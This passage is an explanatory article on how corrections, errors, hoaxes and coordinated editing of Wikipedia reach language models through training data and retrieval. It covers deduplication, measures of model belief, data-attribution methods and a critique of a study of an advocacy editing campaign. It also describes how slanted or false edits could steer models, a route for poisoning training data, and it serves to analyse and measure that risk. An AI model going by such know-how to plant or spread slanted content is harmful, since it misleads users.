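# How corrections and manipulations of Wikipedia and other reference sources reach language models

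## How a sentence on Wikipedia becomes an answer from a model

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. A large language model is a program that generates text, and it gets most of its facts from the text its developers trained it on. That text usually includes Wikipedia, which developers favour over ordinary web pages. When editors change a statement on Wikipedia, models trained afterwards may give a different answer. The spread of a change from a source to the answers of later models is called propagation. Errors and deliberate slants spread in the same way as corrections.

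Suppose Wikipedia has an article on Odile Varnestad, a fictitious Norwegian bridge engineer born in 1947. In November 2022 an editor accidentally swaps two digits, so the article opens "Odile Varnestad (born 1974)". In June 2023 another editor notices the error, finds a good source and restores 1947. Late in 2025 a developer releases a new model, and a user asks it what year Varnestad was born.

### From the edit to the training set

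Most edits go live at once and are reviewed afterwards. Conspicuous damage is usually fixed quickly. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, put the average life of vandalism at a few minutes. On 12 August 2026, someone edited the biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to falsely report his assassination. According to *The correction runs on a different clock*, by the blogger onyxdigital, an automated tool flagged a possible unsourced addition to the biography of a living person, volunteers removed the text, and the page was semi-protected, which blocks changes from accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. A swapped digit in the biography of an obscure engineer is unlikely to trigger much of this response, because the new number is plausible and correctly formatted, and few readers know the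 right one.

While the wrong year is on the page, it gets copied elsewhere. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, issues snapshots, or dated copies of the whole encyclopedia. Its data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, updates them monthly for free users and daily for paying ones. About seven monthly snapshots would contain 1974. A published snapshot does not change, so it keeps the error even after the live page is corrected. A snapshot may miss a short-lived edit, depending on timing. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, also copy the site. They now send Wikipedia more requests than human readers do, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. The most important crawl for training is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows with each crawl.

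Mirrors, biography databases and quiz pages also copy the article, and nobody tells their owners about the correction in June 2023. A developer can't avoid these copies just by excluding wikipedia.org. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found Wikipedia text from other sites in a training set whose makers had excluded that domain.

Next, the developer cuts the collection down. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so the invented sentence can follow a real pipeline. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases that run to the end of 2024. They filtered out spam, very short pages, repetitive text and languages other than English, which reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion. The team then looked for near-duplicates, which match except for small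 differences such as a header or footer. They used MinHash, a method that gives similar documents similar short fingerprints. From each group of near-duplicates they kept the document with the latest crawl date, which left 9.8 billion, about a quarter of the documents that had passed the filters. For the bilingual model in *Gaperon* (2025), near-duplicate removal across 99 Common Crawl snapshots took out 80% of the English data.

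These steps determine whether the wrong year, the corrected year or both stay in the data. The versions of the article with 1974 and 1947 are not exact copies, so the first pass keeps both. The second pass should group them and keep the one crawled most recently, which may not have the most recent text. If a mirror copied the article in March 2023 and Common Crawl visited the mirror in December 2024, that copy is kept over the corrected Wikipedia page crawled in October 2024. The Olmo team also ran the comparison separately within 32 portions of the data, so near-copies in different portions could both remain.

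The Olmo 3 training set also includes a direct copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. In the example, the article contained the error at that time, so the copy has the wrong year, even though the model's web text runs to the end of 2024.

How much a single copy counts depends partly on repetition, because developers often train a model on the same source more than once. The Pile, an older open training set, includes its Wikipedia snapshot three times, and the Olmo team repeated its best-rated web pages up to seven times. The team did not repeat Wikipedia at this stage. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together made up 0.04% of the final mix. Only about 4.2 million of their 6.7 million available documents were included, so the Varnestad article would have had a little less than a two-in-three chance of being among them.

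### From the training set to the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains it using a Wikipedia article as an example. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability next time. This happens for every position in trillions of tokens.

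Each copy of the article in the training data makes the model more likely to continue "Odile Varnestad (born" with the year that copy gives, whether 1974 or 1947. Nothing in the training procedure marks 1947 as a correction of 1974. Unless the article mentions the mix-up, the model learns from two conflicting texts and assigns some probability to each year.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

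exp( −(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each actual token ).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Researchers can compare a model's perplexity on dated versions of an article to estimate which version it matches best, but a change to a single fact barely affects the perplexity of a long passage. Suppose a model gives 1974 a probability of 0.6 and 1947 a probability of 0.1, and the two versions are otherwise equally predictable. In a twelve-token sentence, the version with 1947 has a perplexity about 16% higher. Over a passage of 512 tokens, the difference shrinks to about 0.35%.

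The model can learn the sentence again in another form during later stages of training. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction after the main run, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. The Olmo team calls its version midtraining and used 100 billion tokens for it. About 3% of these were questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the first stage, so it was the raw material for a far larger share of the second, where the wrong year could appear as the answer to a direct question.

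In the last stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, then on judgements of which answers are better, and often with automatic rewards for correct solutions. This mostly shapes how the model responds and reasons, but the example answers also contain facts and can change the birth year a model gives, as any other training text can.

### Two routes to the user

The route described so far, through the weights, is slow because a correction takes effect only when somebody trains a new model on newer text. Ettinger and colleagues report about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their main model, and the gap between the last crawl and publication was closer to a year. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model with web data up to October 2025 and appeared about six months later, in April 2026.

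The other route is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model's weights don't change. Wikimedia Enterprise sells or gives away data feeds that can be used for retrieval. One returns the latest version of a single article on request, and another streams every edit as it happens, including edits that volunteers later fix or hide.

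Through retrieval, an error can therefore spread within minutes and remain after Wikipedia has corrected it. In the August 2026 case, according to tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, the false death was added to Wikipedia at 09:47 UTC and a volunteer removed it at 10:29. At 12:36 a user posted a screenshot in which Google's information panel still showed a date of death. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) classifies this as an AI incident, though the system was a search panel, not a chatbot. Google was already picking up edits quickly by 2018, when Poynter reported that it had listed "Nazism" among the ideologies of the California Republican Party after an edit that lasted less than a minute on Wikipedia.

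Chatbots with search behave similarly. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain recalls publishing a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on his own website, with himself in first place. ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours, too soon for retraining to be a likely explanation.

A test that leaves search on cannot separate the two routes. Suppose a tester asks for Varnestad's birth year in 2026 and gets 1947. The model may have learned the corrected year, or its weights may still favour 1974 while the live Wikipedia page supplies the right answer. In the second case, the error will return whenever the search fails or a user switches it off. An answer of 1974 could likewise come from the weights or from an outdated mirror that the search found. Links under the answer do not show which route produced it, and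 Germain points out that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information.

To test what a model's weights store, the tester asks questions closed-book, with search off and no documents in the prompt. Asking the same questions with search on then shows what retrieval adds.

### What "belief" means for a model

One closed-book answer, given when the model cannot look anything up, is still weak evidence. Models choose their words partly at random, and a small change in the question can change the reply. The closed-book answer a model prefers across many wordings is more useful. We can call this the model's "belief", a word researchers have given a fairly concrete meaning.

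Consistency is the oldest criterion for saying that a model believes something. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) treats a system as believing something, to a degree, if it acts as though the thing were true. In practice, this means the system answers paraphrases of a question consistently and correctly answers questions about what follows from the belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measures consistency with a common score, the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same output.

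Confidence is harder, because each wording has a bias of its own. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with this by treating belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. They put 16 different prompts to a model about the same uncertain yes-or-no matter. Some ask for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For a yes-or-no decision their model is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln( z / (1 − z) ).

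Each prompt has its own α, a general lean towards yes or no, and its own β, which is how strongly the answer follows the belief, z. All the prompts share only z. If a z inferred from some prompts predicts the answers to the rest, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief. Otherwise, there was probably nothing stable to measure. The question "Was Odile Varnestad alive in 1960?" would suit this method well.

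Using a fact in reasoning goes further than either. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on false facts, such as a baking temperature of 450°F for cakes, then set tasks where the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven. For Varnestad, one could ask whether she might have worked as an engineer on a bridge that opened in 1972. A model should answer yes if it has absorbed 1947 and no if it has absorbed 1974. The paper also tests whether a belief survives argument, which helps to separate the two routes because a model may use a false fact from its prompt fluently but drop it when challenged.

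Resistance of this kind differs from confidence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define a belief's stability as the share of other statements, among those the model does not reject, that leave the belief's probability above a threshold when the model takes them as given. A model exposed to both birth years could easily hold a similarly fragile belief about which one is correct.

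The word does not imply that the model has inner experience, that its answer is true, or that it can tell where the answer came from. Whether the word even implies belief is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for belief. Some sceptics go further and argue that a system trained only to predict the next token knows nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it, since keeping track of the truth may be a good way to predict text. They leave open whether models do this. The dispute can mostly stay unresolved in a discussion of propagation, because a wrong birth year does the same harm whether or not the model believes it.

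*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses question-answering to test what a model believes, but warns that this is a narrow test and that consistent answers may not mean consistency in other settings. A model can also complete a memorised sentence with 1974 while answering 1947 to an ordinary question, so measuring its familiarity with a text does not measure its belief in the content.

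### Four kinds of change

A correction brings a statement closer to what independent evidence supports. The June 2023 edit is a correction if its source is independent. A biography database that had copied 1974 from Wikipedia would not be evidence for 1974. An editor who cited it would create a circular citation, nicknamed "citogenesis", in which a claim that starts in a reference source is later cited as evidence for itself.

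Vandals and hoaxers write false things on purpose. A hoaxer wants the claim to pass as fact, while a vandal usually does not care whether anyone is fooled for long. The November 2022 error was unintentional.

In an honest dispute, the evidence conflicts. If a parish register gave someone's birth year as 1947 and a passport gave it as 1949, two careful editors could change the year back and forth in good faith, and the best article might include both. A model that answered with either year would not be clearly wrong.

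Coordinated steering is organised editing or publishing that aims to bias the description of a subject, whether or not each statement is true. A birth year leaves little room for this, so suppose instead that one of Varnestad's bridges had cracked, and her firm paid several people to shorten the passage on the inquiry and lengthen the one on her prizes. Every sentence might be accurate and have a respectable source, but the article would still be slanted because of what was cut and what was added. The evidence that the edits were organised would come from who made them and when.

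These categories can overlap. A paid campaign may plant a hoax, and a paid editor may fix a real mistake. Plain training text gives a developer almost no way to tell the categories apart, because it lacks the editing history and the change from 1974 to 1947 looks just like its reverse. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies some of that history with its feeds, including details about the editor and a score for the risk that others will revert the edit. But that score estimates how other editors will react, and they may revert a true statement or leave a false one alone.

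## Measuring how much a model's facts depend on Wikipedia

The easiest measurement is the share of a model's training text that comes from Wikipedia. In early models, Wikipedia supplied most of the text. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. By 2020, most training text came from web pages. Wikipedia made up 3% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, with its text repeated about 3.4 times during training. It made up about 1.5% of the Pile, even though that dataset included three copies of its Wikipedia snapshot.

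Training sets have since grown to trillions of tokens. English Wikipedia comes to somewhere between 4 and 10 billion, depending on how much of each page a developer keeps and how the software splits the text, so in large models its share has often shrunk to a fraction of a percent. The model may still read each article several times. On average,

readings per article = Wikipedia's share of the mix × tokens trained on ÷ tokens in one copy of Wikipedia.

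### From a small share to several readings

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, published token counts for every source used to train Soofi S, a model funded by the German government. The pool for the first phase of training held 23.05 trillion tokens, 0.22% of which came from five copies of a 10-billion-token English Wikipedia. Training used about 20 trillion of those tokens (87%), so the average article appeared in training about 4.3 times. The second phase used a smaller pool of higher-quality text, with two more copies of Wikipedia, and went through it slightly more than once. This added 2.1 appearances per article, for a total of about 6.4. English Wikipedia made up 0.24% of the text over the whole run. These figures are approximate because the source counts come from different tokenizers.

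The same calculation gives about 2.8 readings for German Wikipedia, even though the team raised the proportion of German text. An edit to the English edition therefore had more than twice as many chances to reach this model as an edit to the German one.

Wikipedia's share of the training data often rises towards the end of training, when developers concentrate their best text. In Soofi S, it rose from 0.22% to 0.32%. In the published mixture for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which Droste and colleagues used for comparison, it rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model whose final training stage, covering the last 1.5 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, included 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia text.

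Even when Wikipedia makes up a large share of the training data, a model may train on the average article less than once. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a 60-billion-token research mixture that was 6.0% Wikipedia. The largest of its models trained on 50 billion tokens and the smallest on 12 billion. If the software sampled each source in proportion to its share of the mixture, the largest model trained on the average article about 0.8 times and the smallest about 0.2 times.

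| Model | Wikipedia's share | Readings per article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3, first stage | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Largest model in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| Soofi S, whole run | 0.24% | 6.4 |

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion tokens they had from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, was trained on its whole data mix, including Wikipedia, for between one and one and a half passes, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The small Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B* (2026) was trained about twice on its encyclopedic text, which made up 3% of the corpus. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a model trained without a Wikipedia dump and without repeating any document. Practice varies too much to support a general rule about how heavily developers weight Wikipedia.

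### Why share is not influence

These figures count only text that a developer has labelled as Wikipedia. The model in *OPEN-1B* still learned from Wikipedia through FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched a 97-million-page version of that collection for the answers to 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a test written from Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 pages with the best word overlap, kept those that contained the answer, and used a language model to check whether the surrounding text answered the question. They found answers to 70.9% of the questions, which they attribute to the amount of Wikipedia content in the collection.

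Models often can't give an answer even when it appears in their training text. Models of about 2 billion parameters trained on this collection gave the exact answer to only 11% to 17% of those questions closed-book. They were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared on more than 50 pages as when it appeared on one to five.

Paraphrases are harder to count than copies. Soofi S also trained on SYNTH, a set of 79.6 million texts that its makers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, an average of nearly 1,400 texts, or about 700,000 words, per article. Droste and colleagues put two copies of the English part of SYNTH into their first pool. Those copies total 120 billion tokens, 2.4 times as much text as their five copies of the entire English Wikipedia, and none of it counts towards the 0.24%. A changed sentence in one of those source articles could therefore reach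 the model in many different wordings.

Such text also passes from one developer to another. Droste and colleagues say that one of Nvidia's public training sets includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content. *Motif 3* (2026) drew about 70% of its 12.5 trillion tokens from the Nvidia collection that contains this set. It is unclear how much of that text derives from Wikipedia.

For these reasons, the official share understates Wikipedia's influence. But it can overstate that influence when other sources state the same facts. If the Norwegian road authority's website gives Odile Varnestad's birth year, a model could learn it without training on her Wikipedia article, and training on the article six times might add little. A model can also infer a fact from text that doesn't state it directly. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek,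 Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

### How many Wikipedia facts models recall

Another approach is to test the finished model. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used software to pick up to three names from each passage. They used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could supply each name without the passage. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) recalled roughly half of the names. This count is generous because the test required only one success in three prompts, accepted near-synonyms, and left out numbers and dates, such as Varnestad's birth year.

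Martin and Van Durme (2026) got a lower figure with a stricter test in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*. They broke English Wikipedia articles into single claims and turned the claims into questions. Seven open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters answered an average of 35.8% of the questions closed-book, and the best, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 45.4%. With the article in the prompt, the average rose to 92.0%, so most of the questions were answerable.

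Martin and Van Durme also wrote questions about facts that appear in other language editions but are missing from the English article. The same models answered 36.9% of these closed-book, so a fact's absence from the English article made no visible difference to recall. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty and the models had probably trained on the other editions too. Still, it is a reason not to treat recall of a Wikipedia fact as evidence that the model learned it from Wikipedia, or at least from the article a tester has in mind.

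### Tracing an answer to its documents

Researchers use data attribution methods to find out where a fact came from. These methods estimate which training documents contributed to a given output, but they differ a good deal in what they measure.

The simplest is to look for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares a model's answer with the full training data of the OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

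1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The tool multiplies together how common each token is across the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest product, which tend to be long and to contain rare words. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
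4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by word overlap with the question and the answer together.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the positions in the training text in advance by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words. If a model wrote a full sentence about Varnestad, the tool might find both her Wikipedia article and a mirror of it, but an answer of just "1974" would give it almost nothing to match. The tool also misses paraphrases, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output.

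Gradient similarity can get past differences in wording. When a model trains on a document, the software computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. A question paired with its answer has a gradient too. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the document also makes that answer more likely. In symbols, let g(d) be the gradient for document d, g(q) the gradient for the question and answer, and η the size of the training step. One step on d changes the model's loss on q, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, by about

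−η × g(d) · g(q),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Documents with unusually large gradients can dominate a ranking of this kind, so researchers usually divide by the lengths of both lists:

score(d, q) = g(d) · g(q) / ( |g(d)| × |g(q)| ).

Akyürek and colleagues tested how well such scores find the real source of a fact. They took facts that a model had not learned, trained it further on them, and checked whether each method could identify the sentences responsible. On real facts, a plain search for shared words did better than the gradient methods, even though it did not use the model at all. On invented facts with varied wording, the gradient methods were much more competitive. The researchers suspected that the gradient methods struggled partly because of saturation, meaning that once a model has learned a fact, another sentence stating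 it produces hardly any gradient to detect. Saturation is a problem for studying Wikipedia because a finished model may have been trained on the same facts many times.

TrackStar, a newer gradient method, can handle models with billions of parameters and collections of more than 160 billion tokens, according to Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*. They paired it with MAGIC, which estimates what would have happened without a document:

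influence of d on q = loss on q after training without d − loss on q after training with d.

Measuring each document's influence directly would take a new training run for every document. MAGIC instead saves the state of a single run at each step and works backwards through it to calculate how much each document contributed to the final loss. This comes closest to what people usually mean by influence, but it describes only the recorded run. Applying it to a commercial model's original training requires access to that training.

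### The Pro-Animal Wikipedians study

Brazilek and colleagues used these tools to study a real editing campaign, covering 125 edits on 115 pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These volunteers add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The researchers describe the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules, but also as deliberately making animal welfare more prominent. The campaign is therefore coordinated steering, even though every statement it added may well be true.

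In the first experiment, the researchers took 31 of the pages and paired sections on animal welfare with comparable sections on other topics, such as store locations or company history. This gave them 36 pairs, or 72 sections. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same organisations and people, then used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank the 72 sections for each question. The animal welfare sections took 68.0% of the top five places for the animal welfare questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They took 51.7% for the general questions, which is indistinguishable from chance.

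For the second experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 1B further on 118 campaign sections and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated the training with five random seeds, each of which put the texts in a different order, and used MAGIC to estimate the influence of each text. With every seed, the ten most influential texts for the animal welfare questions were all campaign sections, compared with four to six of the top ten for the general questions. Campaign sections were also slightly more influential than the random passages on the general questions, a difference that was statistically significant for four of the five seeds, but the difference was 6 to 30 times larger on the animal welfare questions.

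The sections that repeatedly ranked in the top ten gave concrete details, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027 or a politician's record on a particular ballot measure. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on only the campaign sections and another on only the control passages, then measured the perplexity of each kind of text.

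| Text | Original model | Trained on campaign text | Trained on control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign sections | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Control passages | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

The model trained on the campaign text had 32% lower perplexity on that text than the model trained on the control text. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle animal welfare, and that it has already done so in the leading commercial models.

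### Testing the claim

The experiments support a much narrower conclusion, because the researchers ranked the campaign sections against only 36 others, which they had chosen themselves and none of which were about animal welfare. When the question is about hens, a section on a supermarket's egg policy should rank above one on its store locations, and a keyword search would probably give the same order. The result doesn't show where the edits would rank among the billions of documents that Llama trained on. It also doesn't show that Llama trained on the edits, because software can compute a gradient for any text, including text written after the model was finished.

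The MAGIC runs do measure cause and effect, but in an artificial setting where half of the texts came from the campaign. If the 118 sections average 300 tokens each, they would make up about one token in 120 million in a training run like that of Soofi S, with 6.4 passes over every article. An effect that is clear when half of the texts come from the campaign could easily be undetectable at that level.

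The controls are also a problem, because the random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare or the companies in question. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the campaign's edits from the effect of any text on the subject. Brazilek and colleagues considered using the versions of the articles from before the edits, but decided against it because the overlap in content would have weakened the contrast. Yet that is the comparison needed to learn what the edits changed. The researchers suggest that future work should use animal welfare text by other writers.

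The internal check on MAGIC looks sound. In each of ten runs, the researchers left out five subsets of the texts and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones, and the rankings agreed perfectly every time. They report a p-value below 10⁻²³ for each run, but this is far too small if each correlation rests on five subsets, as the description implies, because a perfect ranking would then arise by chance once in 120 tries. Ten perfect rankings are still convincing evidence that MAGIC calculated the influences correctly within this small experiment.

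The perplexity result is weaker than it looks. The abstract refers to held-out text, meaning text the model had not trained on, but the methods section describes no such set. According to that section, the researchers tested each model on the same two collections they used for training. Almost any model gets better at predicting text it has just seen, so the improvement may reflect a good deal of memorised wording. None of the tests examined what a chatbot tells a user, a gap that Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge.

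To extrapolate to commercial models, they compare a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, with Wikipedia included once, to a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with Wikipedia effectively included nine times (triple weight over three passes). Since 15 ÷ 9 is about 1.7, they argue that the larger model would dilute an edit only slightly, and they settle on a dilution factor of 2 to 5.

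Nine repetitions of Wikipedia is a plausible guess, given the 6.4 for Soofi S. But it multiplies triple weight by three passes, which may count the same repetition twice, as it would for the Pile. Brazilek and colleagues also state that every known pretraining mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, which is not true of Olmo 3's first stage or of *OPEN-1B*. With Olmo 3's 0.7 repetitions in place of nine, their formula gives a factor of about 22. A bigger problem is that the formula starts from an effect observed in a training run on 236 texts, half of them from the campaign, rather than in a model trained on Wikipedia once among a trillion tokens.

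They also argue that news reports and press releases repeat the same facts and so reinforce the edits. That may be right, but it would make the edits less necessary. If the trade press reported a supermarket's broken promise, the model might have linked the company with caged hens even if nobody had edited Wikipedia.

The paper discloses that its authors have ties to animal welfare research groups, and it recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an independent replication would be very valuable. The researchers offer their models and data on request.

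### What a clean estimate would require

A clean estimate starts from a definition. One reasonable choice is

dependence = closed-book accuracy with Wikipedia in training − closed-book accuracy without it,

for a fixed set of facts. If a model answered 36% of the questions with Wikipedia and 30% without, its dependence would be 6 percentage points, or one in six of the facts it gets right. Measuring this means training two otherwise identical models, with other text filling the gap so that both read the same number of tokens. The setup in *OPEN-1B* would suit the purpose, since the run is small (400 billion tokens) and its developers fixed the order of the documents in a reproducible way.

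Training a model "without Wikipedia" can mean several things, and each measures something different. Removing only the official dump would show what a developer gains by including it. Also removing mirrors and near-copies would show how much the model depends on Wikipedia's text, wherever it appears. To measure dependence on the work of Wikipedia's editors, researchers would also have to remove paraphrases, synthetic text such as SYNTH, and pages whose authors got their facts from Wikipedia. Those pages may be impossible to identify.

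The facts should be a random sample, chosen before anyone has seen a model's answers, and should include dates and numbers. The researchers would record how many independent sources state each fact, because dependence is probably much higher for an obscure engineer's birth year than for the capital of France. They would also ask every question in several wordings and repeat the training with different seeds to measure how much scores vary when the training data stays the same. Even with 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 36% is about 1.5 points, so a gap of less than 3 points would be hard to tell from chance.

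Measuring the effect of an editing campaign requires a finer comparison. Researchers would train one model on the articles from before the edits and another on the edited versions, with Wikipedia making up a realistic share of the training data for both. They would compare the two models' answers to questions that ordinary users ask, including questions that don't mention the campaign's cause. They would also train a third model on articles to which uninvolved writers had added the same amount of material on the subject, to test whether the campaign's particular choices made any difference.

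## Judging how long false or slanted text survives on Wikipedia

False or slanted text on Wikipedia can enter a training set only if somebody copies the page while the text is there. Models' exposure to a bad edit therefore depends largely on its survival time, the interval between the edit going live and somebody undoing it. A false sentence that lasts six minutes will probably miss every monthly snapshot, while one that lasts six years will be in about seventy of them, and in any crawls and mirrors that copied the page during that time.

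Typical survival times can mislead because survival times vary so widely. Suppose 99 acts of vandalism last five minutes each and one false birth year lasts twelve months. The typical bad edit lasts five minutes, but the birth year accounts for 99.9% of the time when a crawler could have copied something false. Most of the errors in a snapshot taken at a random moment will be long-lived, even if nearly all errors are short-lived.

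### Vandalism and hoaxes

Vandalism disappears quickly in large part because bots undo suspicious edits around the clock. Carlini and colleagues give an average of a few minutes, which describes normal conditions, when the bots are running. When the bots go offline, damaging edits stay up far longer, as Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, citing work by Geiger and Halfaker.

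Hoaxes are written to look like ordinary articles, so bots are less help in finding them. The largest study of how long they last is *Disinformation on the Web* by Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016). It covers 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about things that did not exist, all of which editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles in a process called patrolling, which reached 80% of them within an hour of creation. The researchers measured survival from this check until someone flagged the article as a hoax.

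| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Nearly all hoaxes that are caught are caught during patrol. A hoax that survives its first day has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to keep surviving.

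These figures also give a rough idea of how many hoaxes a copy of Wikipedia would contain. The 4% of hoaxes that outlived a month account for at least about 85% of the time that hoaxes spent online. This estimate assumes that every hoax caught within a month lasted as long as its row in the table allows, and that every other hoax lasted as briefly as possible (30 days, or 365 for those that passed a year). If every hoax lasted only the minimum for its row, the mean survival time would still be 4.7 days, although nine in ten were gone within an hour. The 21,218 hoaxes would then have spent a total of about 100,000 days online. Over the roughly eight years between the start of patrolling and the study's publication, that means at least 30 of these hoaxes were online on an average day. That is a tiny number in an encyclopedia of millions of articles, but many of the same hoaxes would appear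 in successive snapshots.

The true number is higher, because the study could only count hoaxes that somebody had caught. When Kumar and colleagues ran their own detection software over Wikipedia's revision history, they found some that editors had missed. Undetected hoaxes also make it hard to tell whether Wikipedia has improved. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) used a public list of hoaxes that had either gone undetected for more than a month or been covered by reliable media. Most dated from 2005 to 2007, and the number fell from 2008. Patrolling probably explains part of the fall, but recent years also look cleaner than they were because a hoax written in 2020 has had much less time to be found than one written in 2005.

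Editors tend to leave a hoax alone once it gets past patrol. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Hoaxpedia*, collected 311 hoaxes and compared them with real articles on similar subjects. Sentence length and reading difficulty were almost identical. They also divided the editing histories of 164 of the hoaxes into quarters and measured bursts of activity in each. In the two middle quarters, hoaxes scored 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.17 and 0.22 for real articles. In the last quarter they scored 0.75, compared with 0.42. The late burst is partly a result of how the hoaxes were selected, since an article joins a list of known hoaxes when editors gather to expose it. The low scores in the middle quarters are more informative, because few people were working on the page and so few had a chance to notice the problem.

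Readers can't be relied on to catch false articles. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick out the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to trust whichever article was better formatted. In the same study, 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views before anyone flagged them. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never took place, held Wikipedia's "good article" badge for about five years until editors exposed it in 2012.

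All these figures concern whole articles about invented things. In the Odile Varnestad example, the subject is real and only the birth year is wrong. The best-known case of a false claim in an article about a real subject is the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, which linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months in 2005. Kumar and colleagues left such errors out because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single statement as false. This gap matters for language models because people mostly ask about things that exist. A researcher could narrow it by sampling edits that corrected a date or number using an independent source, then searching each page's history for the edit that introduced the error. This would still miss errors that nobody has corrected, which have the longest survival times.

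### Circular citation

An error usually becomes easier to remove when more people look at it. Circular citation reverses this, because the attention produces footnotes. The loop runs as follows:

1. An editor adds a claim with no source.
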